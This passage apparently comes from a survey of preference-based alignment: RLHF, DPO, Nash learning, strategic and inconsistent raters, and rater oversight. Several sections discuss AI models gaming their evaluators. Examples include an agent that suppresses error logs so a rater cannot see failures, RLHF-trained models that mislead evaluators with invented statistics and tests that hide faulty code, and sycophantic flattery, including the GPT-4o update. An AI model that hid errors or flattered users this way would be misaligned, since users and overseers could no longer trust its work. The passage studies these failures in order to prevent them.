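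Both papers find that RLHF can do very badly under an extreme mismatch, and that some loss is unavoidable even with matching data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the supervised models, which should have kept the mismatch modest. Rufus-Air's developers used an existing reward model, so they had no assurance that its training comparisons resembled their own model's answers.

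The choice of comparisons can matter even without an extreme mismatch. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated the rewards that groups with different political leanings assign to the possible answers to 1,519 survey questions. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking that RLHF or DPO would learn, and for 136 it could change the top option. These figures are for survey options and do not measure how often this happens with language model answers.

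### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, uses no reward and instead treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, a randomly chosen user picks the better answer, and each player tries to win as often as possible. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes this policy as having a win rate of one half against any other model that gives one answer.

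If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the three-answer Condorcet cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(β), the lowest that any method can guarantee. The proof bounds the logistic curve by straight lines. For β = 5, each unit of a policy's average utility adds at most 1.25 to its win rate, and each unit of its opponent's average utility subtracts at least 0.493. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, even against the policy with the highest average utility. So 1.25 times the equilibrium policy's average utility must be at least 0.493 times its opponent's, which means the opponent's is at most about 2.5 times as high. The argument also holds under a KL limit if both players must obey it, and for any choice of comparisons that gives every pair some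 chance of appearing.

However, Nash learning has to learn the win rate of every pair of answers, whereas a reward model learns one score per answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) analyses a related method. If pairs are chosen at random, the amount of data it needs is proportional to the number of pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 answers. If one answer in each comparison comes from the current policy, that factor falls from 4,950 to 99, but raters then have to provide labels during training. For free text, the developer also needs a model that predicts win rates for new pairs. Training uses self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself, so its target keeps changing.

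*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports an argument by the inventors of Nash learning that the method can preserve more varied answers than reward-based methods. But according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, adding a near-copy of an answer can change the equilibrium distribution of answers, however similar the two are, although adding an exact copy does no harm.

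Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but RLHF can give users higher average utility. In the earlier 51/49 example, Nash learning would always give A, while RLHF ranks B first, and B has the higher average utility under the evenly spaced utilities assumed there.

### What more information about raters buys

A developer needs two comparisons per person to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that splits evenly into two camps with strong views. If people judged the same pair twice with independent errors, indifferent raters would repeat their choice half the time, while raters with strong views (β = 5 and a utility gap of 1) would repeat it 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences. A developer could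 then optimise average utility or another measure of welfare.

Shirali and colleagues divide users into types with different rewards. They use pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across types. This estimate lets them partly correct DPO.

With more data, they can learn the policy that is best for the average reward. Suppose that every type labels every pair, all types are equally common, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. The correct loss then uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, multiplying the odds for each type gives

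P(all prefer y₁) / P(all prefer y₂) = exp( sum of the types' reward gaps )

The sum is the number of types times the average gap, so unanimous choices reveal exactly what the developer wants to know.

For example, one type of user might gain 3 from the first answer over the second, while two other types each lose 1. The average gain is 0.33, but the first answer wins only 49.7% of anonymous comparisons. All three types prefer the first answer 6.9% of the time and the second 2.5% of the time, a ratio of e. Unanimous labels therefore favour the first answer, which has the higher average, but they make up only 9% of the data.

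Shirali and colleagues prove that discarding the other 91% is unavoidable for a broad class of direct losses like DPO's. With more than three types, any loss in this class that leads to the best policy with unlimited data must discard every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels but requires training and storing more models.

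They tested the unanimous-label loss with three simulated types who preferred short, medium and long texts. The trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They kept sampling simulated preferences for each pair until all three types agreed, so this comparison does not account for the labels they discarded.

If the system can also identify its users, it can give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues keep a separate policy for each known group and mix the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. With one comparison per user, their method's distortion approaches at most D(β) for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone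 in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one error-free comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. D(β) is infinite for error-free raters, so all three figures are far better than the theory guarantees. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and they describe the study as exploratory.

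### Protecting minorities

A policy with high average utility can serve a minority badly. Chakraborty and colleagues, in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), argue that RLHF may follow the majority and ignore minorities. Gölz and colleagues describe a max–min approach in which developers group raters by their preferences, train a reward model for each group, and optimise the policy for the group with the lowest reward.

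Shirali and colleagues show that comparisons alone are not enough for this objective, because they do not show which group is worse off. In the opening example, if everyone outside the small group values X at 0 and Y at 0.05, the max–min policy gives X about 5% of the time. If they value X at 0.95 and Y at 1, it gives X about 95% of the time, even though raters make the same choices in both cases. Under weak regularity conditions, they also prove that only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, up to a constant, ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. They still accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

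A developer can also choose a zero point by convention. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two options. They treat max–min protection as a special case of limiting how much harm the system may do to anyone. If the system only ever chose between X and Y, any departure from a coin toss would harm one group, so the max–min policy would be a coin toss. With many prompts, each group could accept small losses in exchange for gains on the questions it cares about more. This baseline fixes the zero point, but comparing the sizes of different people's gains still requires an assumption such as a common β.

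### Raters who misreport to steer the result

All these guarantees assume that raters answer honestly. Raters who will use the system themselves may have a reason to answer dishonestly, and asking how strongly they feel gives them a new way to influence the result, by exaggerating. Suppose three people would gain 1, −0.4 and −0.4 from X instead of Y, and the developer averages their reports. X wins if everyone is honest, but either of the last two can make Y win by reporting −1.

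A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences. For people whose utilities are weighted sums of known features, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a procedure is strategyproof exactly when it in effect offers each person a menu of possible model behaviours and selects their favourite. The menu may depend on other people's reports but not on the person's own. No one has yet fully described the procedures that satisfy this condition, even in simpler settings.

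Voting separately on each choice the system will face is strategyproof, because a person can report only which option they prefer and cannot exaggerate how much. But this voting discards information about the intensity of preferences, which would reduce distortion. A random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences throughout, is also strategyproof, because a person's report matters only if they are chosen. In the opening example, it gives X 10% of the time, and average utility is about 0.05, half of what always giving X would achieve. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the expected effects of a random dictatorship, so the developer does not have to train a separate model for each person.

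They assume that the developer already has each person's reported preferences and need not estimate them from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) study that estimation problem and propose an approximately strategyproof method called the Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). Medians resist exaggeration because making an extreme report more extreme does not change them. In the three-person example, the median is −0.4 whether or not someone exaggerates, so Y wins even though X has the higher average utility.

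## Raters who cannot see or check everything

Even honest raters who all want the same thing can make the same mistake if a bad answer looks good. Suppose a wrong answer is more convincing than the right one, so raters choose it 60% of the time. Collecting more comparisons then makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking. The right answer has a 17% chance of winning a majority of 10 comparisons, about a 2% chance with 100, and practically no chance with 10,000.

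### Judging by what is visible

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what a policy did. A user of a chatbot, for instance, may rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. Let s be everything that happens during a task, G(s) its true total reward, and o the part that the rater sees. The rater considers several histories possible and gives each a probability B(s|o). The rater then values what they see at its average reward under those beliefs,

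V(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s)

and chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with V in place of the true reward.

A developer who ignores the rater's limited view fits a reward model as usual. If each history always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead to V, up to a constant. Training then rewards the policy for how good its work looks. For any policy,

apparent reward = true reward + average overestimation − average underestimation

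The policy that looks best to raters can have a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward than the policy that is actually best. When it does, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises both its apparent reward and the rater's overestimation, and overjustification when a policy gives up true reward to reduce underestimation. They prove that at least one of the two must occur in this case. The theorem also covers DPO, and neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

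In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1, and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent has suppressed the error message. The rater sees only the log. If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, the agent may have stopped after installing the driver, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure.

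The table covers two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the driver | True reward, case 1 | Apparent reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 | Apparent reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
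| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA openly, but hiding errors looks better to the rater unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a concealed failure. RLHF then favours an installation that fails nine times in ten, merely because the log lets the rater see that the agent hid nothing. When CUDA has some chance of working but less than one in three, stopping never looks best to the rater, however much or little they suspect a concealed failure.

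The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because apparent and true reward would then have the same average. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

### What developers can recover if they know the rater's beliefs

Even if the developer knows the rater's beliefs B(s|o) exactly and accounts for them when fitting the reward, comparisons may fail to distinguish some reward functions, because the differences between them average to zero under those beliefs after every observation. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the true total reward of every history, up to a constant, if and only if no such difference can arise from rewards attached to individual states.

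The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's comparisons determine only the average reward of the two cases. The true total is 11 for both. If the rater thinks them equally likely, totals of 31 with suppression and −9 without it also average 11 and would produce the same choices. A policy trained on those totals would suppress errors, even though the developer's model of the rater was correct.

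In a second example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, whose default settings log only errors. Installing NumPy successfully with these settings leaves the same log as stopping after Python. But the developer can work out the reward for stopping from the other possible logs, then use the ambiguous log to work out the reward for the unlogged success, and so recover all the rewards. Comparisons also determine the true total reward when random noise affects what the rater sees, provided the noise is in principle invertible and the rater updates beliefs by Bayes' rule from a prior that gives every possible history a nonzero probability.

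Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations based on these examples. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory left the reward ambiguous in that case.

In practice, developers would know a rater's beliefs only approximately. When there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionate error in the inferred reward. Obtaining those beliefs at all is harder, because they differ between people and nobody imagines the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them.

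### Beliefs about what the model can do

A rater who sees only part of a task must guess how well the agent would continue. The regret rule of Knox and colleagues assumes that raters imagine the agent will play perfectly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters instead imagine the agent they believe they are training. Suppose a risky move leads to a position where the agent will either win 1 or lose 1, while a safe move earns 0. A rater who expects perfect play prefers the risky move. If the trained agent would lose from that position 60% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2 on average, and the rater's preference has taught the agent to choose the worse move.

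The ideal belief, by their definition, is the one that leads to the best policy the agent can reach from the available comparisons. They prove a bound on the cost of departing from it. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, measured against its value under that best policy, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is now the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 can cost up to 5. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that learns each situation separately. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by inserting the largest one, but opposite errors can cost more than that. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the rater values them at 0.4 and 0.6, neither error exceeds 0.6, yet choosing the wrong action loses 1.

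They also simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated rater assumed either the right amount of randomness or a wrong one.

| Agent's random moves | Average return if the rater assumes none | Average return if the rater assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

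The results only partly support the idea. An accurate belief helped when the agent was very unreliable, but at 10% it was worse than assuming the agent was perfect.

They tested whether such beliefs affect real people by showing participants a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it driving badly, or no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen bad driving chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The effect was small, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

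These beliefs, like the choice between regret and summed reward, could matter when raters judge part of a long task, but not when they compare complete answers to a prompt. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the current policy's behaviour, because showing only flattering samples would manipulate them.

### Rare prompts with biased feedback

Raters may judge most prompts well and share a bias on a few topics. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a lower bound for this situation. A share α of prompts is hard, and there are two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on those prompts. Following the policy suited to the wrong world costs Δ on average. On hard prompts, the raters' choices depart from an even split by ε. On all others they are coin tosses, which give no clue about which world is real. After n prompts, every method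 loses at least

(Δ/4) · exp( −n · α · κ ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

in one of the worlds. For small ε, κ is about 8ε². If 1% of prompts are hard and raters split 60 to 40 on them, the bound is still 11% of Δ after 1,000 prompts, and it takes about 4,000 to bring it down to 1%.

A tool that flags the hard prompts lets the developer collect labels only where they are informative. In the same example, a majority vote over about 230 flagged comparisons reduces the expected loss to 1% of Δ. Without the tool, the developer would have to label about 23,000 random prompts to include that many hard ones. The tool reduces the number of labels, but it still has to search about 23,000 prompts. The formula for the flagged case keeps the factor 1/α because Gaikwad counts prompts searched rather than labels.

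An imperfect tool saves fewer labels. If it flags 80% of hard prompts and 5% of the others, only 14% of the flagged prompts are hard, so getting 230 useful labels requires about 1,650 labels in total.

Gaikwad's definition of the bias has a more serious problem. It makes raters lean towards the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other. Suppose A is better in the first world and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second world B is better, but raters choose it only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. The labels follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of them can distinguish the worlds, whether or not the prompts are flagged. The proof instead treats the labels as leaning in opposite directions in the two worlds, which describes feedback that weakly favours the better answer in both. When feedback is misleading, a flag helps only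 if the developer also knows the direction of the bias or sends the flagged prompts to better judges.

Gaikwad's working paper suggests flagging prompts on which two reward models disagree, or on which a reward model performs badly on a small audited set. It outlines simulations but reports no results. Comparing two reward models won't reveal any bias that both have learned from the same raters. The audit is more plausible, but it needs trustworthy judgements on the topics where ordinary raters fail.

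### An experiment with misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects real people's judgement of a model's outputs. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small for the time, on two tasks whose correct answers the researchers knew. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage but had far too little time to read it all. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

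For the questions, one reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments and another on general chatbot comparisons. The programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This measure correlated with evaluators' judgements almost as closely as those judgements correlated with one another.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
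| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up performing worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF.

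The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness as a control, accuracy rose and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The rise in false acceptance also matches the definition of deceptive inflation for outputs that are either right or wrong.

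The experiment used two tasks, small models and tight time limits. The programming reward came from tests rather than raters, so the question-answering results are more direct evidence about RLHF.

### How optimisation amplifies flattery

A wrong answer can appeal to raters because it agrees with the user, even without a clever argument. A sycophantic model endorses what the user appears to believe even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. The reward model trained on human preferences also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

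Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which tendency wins under optimisation. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. By the formula for the optimal policy,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the optimal policy agrees 29% of the time at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 0.1.

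With a strong KL penalty, the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers are enough to predict which group training will make more common. With a weaker penalty, a few high scores can reverse that result. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 1% score 3. If 20% of answers agree before training, that share falls to 12% at λ = 1 but rises to 51% at λ = 0.5. A developer who tested only λ = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

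Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to raters. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive. An agreeing answer can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower reward. For example, one that beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time and a tenth only 1% of the time wins 54% of its comparisons, but its reward is below the corrections' average.

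One study measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, the study generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-reward answer out of n increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

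One proposed correction subtracts λ log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, whenever this amount is positive. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, in KL divergence, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. The correction does not remove sycophancy already in the reference model, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit. The paper that proposes the correction does not test it.

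The reference model's initial sycophancy may matter more than its amplification by preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three open model families. Much of it came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often had little or no further effect. In all three families, the four most sycophantic data sets came from supervised fine-tuning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three preference data sets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These findings are compatible with the formula, which multiplies the reference model's starting odds, but they are evidence against treating raters as the main source of sycophancy in every model.

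### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

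The checks before release had a similar weakness, since users' approval influenced the decision to release the model as well as its training. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results.

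OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and memories of past conversations. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be, but it does show that a developer can miss the problem while users report satisfaction.

### Time, tools and AI critics

Developers can give raters more time, better tools or an AI critic that points out errors. Wen and colleagues' experiment included partial versions of the first two. People without a time limit made the judgements behind the task-specific reward, but the trained model still misled evaluators who later had three minutes. The programming evaluators could run code, but the model's faulty programs passed their tests.

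An aid that catches most errors may also protect less than its success rate implies. Suppose a critic cuts convincing wrong answers from 1% of the reference model's output to 0.1%. Their rarity protects as little here as it did with the overscored answer discussed earlier, and lowering the KL weight by a third would cancel the critic's benefit. A fair test of an aid would therefore use answers from a policy trained against raters who had that aid.

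When Wen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, researchers had proposed AI-written critiques, debates between models, automatic test cases and splitting tasks into smaller parts, but most had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues tested one detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model.

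Thorough checks can still help even if they cover only some of the data, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing expensive judgements based on full information with cheap ones. In the opening example, where raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, reliably checking more than a sixth of the comparisons would make the right answer win most of them. If training made the wrong answer so convincing that raters preferred it 90% of the time, the developer would have to check more than 44%.

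## How raters behave in real annotation work

The theory assumes that a rater has a stable preference between any two answers and departs from it only through random errors of a known form. Real raters are often crowd workers or contractors who judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. Researchers can check how well real raters fit the assumption by comparing different raters' judgments and by having the same rater judge the same pair twice.

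### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, whom the researchers had selected mainly for the quality of their writing.

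Recent agreement rates cover much the same range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

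Agreement of around 70% is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters sometimes disagree. If two raters share a true reward and each independently picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to p of about 84%, or a reward gap of about 1.6 if every pair is equally hard. When two answers are equally good, agreement falls to 50% even though neither rater has made a mistake.

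### Why agreement is not accuracy

The formula gives the same agreement for p and 1 − p. Two raters agree 82% of the time whether nine raters in ten spot a convincing wrong answer or nine in ten are fooled by it. Raters who share a weakness can therefore agree very often. Anthropic's raters, for example, often preferred answers with broken web links, although clicking on a link would have exposed the problem.

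To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need a standard from outside the group of raters. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a more expert team labelled 210 examples, and the trained raters matched that team 91% of the time on average. Across the whole data set, all three raters agreed in 81% of cases. The 91% figure also measures agreement, since the experts could be wrong too.

Pooling several raters helps if their errors are independent. In the summarisation data, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts 78% if raters and researchers all make independent errors at the same rate, so the raters' errors were apparently not all shared. But this comparison cannot detect mistakes that the researchers also made. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, split its data into random halves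 and got nearly the same pooled preferences from each, with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. A bias common to all the raters would have appeared in both halves, so this check could not detect it either.

### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters may disagree because their preferences really differ, or because neither has a firm preference. Asking each of them again helps to tell these cases apart.

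In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

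The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but the results roughly fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time makes the same choice twice 68% of the time, and choices between closely matched answers should be the least stable. The researchers dropped the slight preferences before testing their reward model, and Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its 2022 data. This removes unreliable labels, but it can make the remaining win rates more lopsided than the raters' actual preferences, which inflates the reward gaps.

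Raters are more consistent in some other judgements. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two answers were. When they saw a pair again with the answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' responses on a range from no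 signal to a strong one, and distinguish four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to respond.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording or context.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or does not read the answer.
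- A genuine preference is a real attitude, usually stable over time and across wordings, though it may not be fully formed.

Four proposed tests of a rater's consistency are repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing items that involve the same value. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative" would pass all four, because the misreading is consistent.

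Few preference data sets contain the repeated items needed for the repetition and rewording tests. Ghafouri and colleagues were able to apply these tests to the scores people gave chatbot answers in PRISM and to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

The paper reports 683 cases in PRISM in which one person scored two near-duplicate items, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. That share overstates inconsistency, because in 70 of the 136 cases the two answers were not identical and may have deserved different scores. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

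The strictest test covers 44 cases in which a person gave inconsistent scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, the 57% share of non-attitudes does not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

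Non-attitudes about greetings should do little harm in RLHF. A rater with no preference between two greetings chooses at random, so the reward model correctly learns to score them equally. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that random choice can reasonably model weak preferences. They are more concerned about judgements that vary systematically with features the reward model should ignore, such as wording. They considered three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms to be equivalent requests in different words.

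| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, many raters changed their scores a lot, but the average barely moved because the changes cancelled out. For the reactor, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and recruiting more raters would not remove that shift. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse, but in 8% of the ratings the milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher. Seven pairs are too few to show how common either problem is, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent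 or worse.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they calculated an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of the rater's scores within a theme divided by the variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random. Most raters had a ratio below 1, so their scores followed the themes at least somewhat.

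The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters and a cut-off of 50 points. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

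The labels clearly depend on who is in the panel, but the filtered labels may not be better. Prompts within a theme differ in severity, so someone who scores a mild privacy question at 20 and a serious one at 90 will have high variance within that theme, while someone who scores every privacy question at 80 will look consistent. Filtering may therefore remove people who pay attention to detail, or people who are genuinely more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

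Developers could not use age, education, politics or psychological measures to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because these explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues instead suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This costs little, but for a rater who gives the same answer 68% of the time, 20 repeats leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the check would identify only the most erratic raters.

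### Choices that someone secretly swapped

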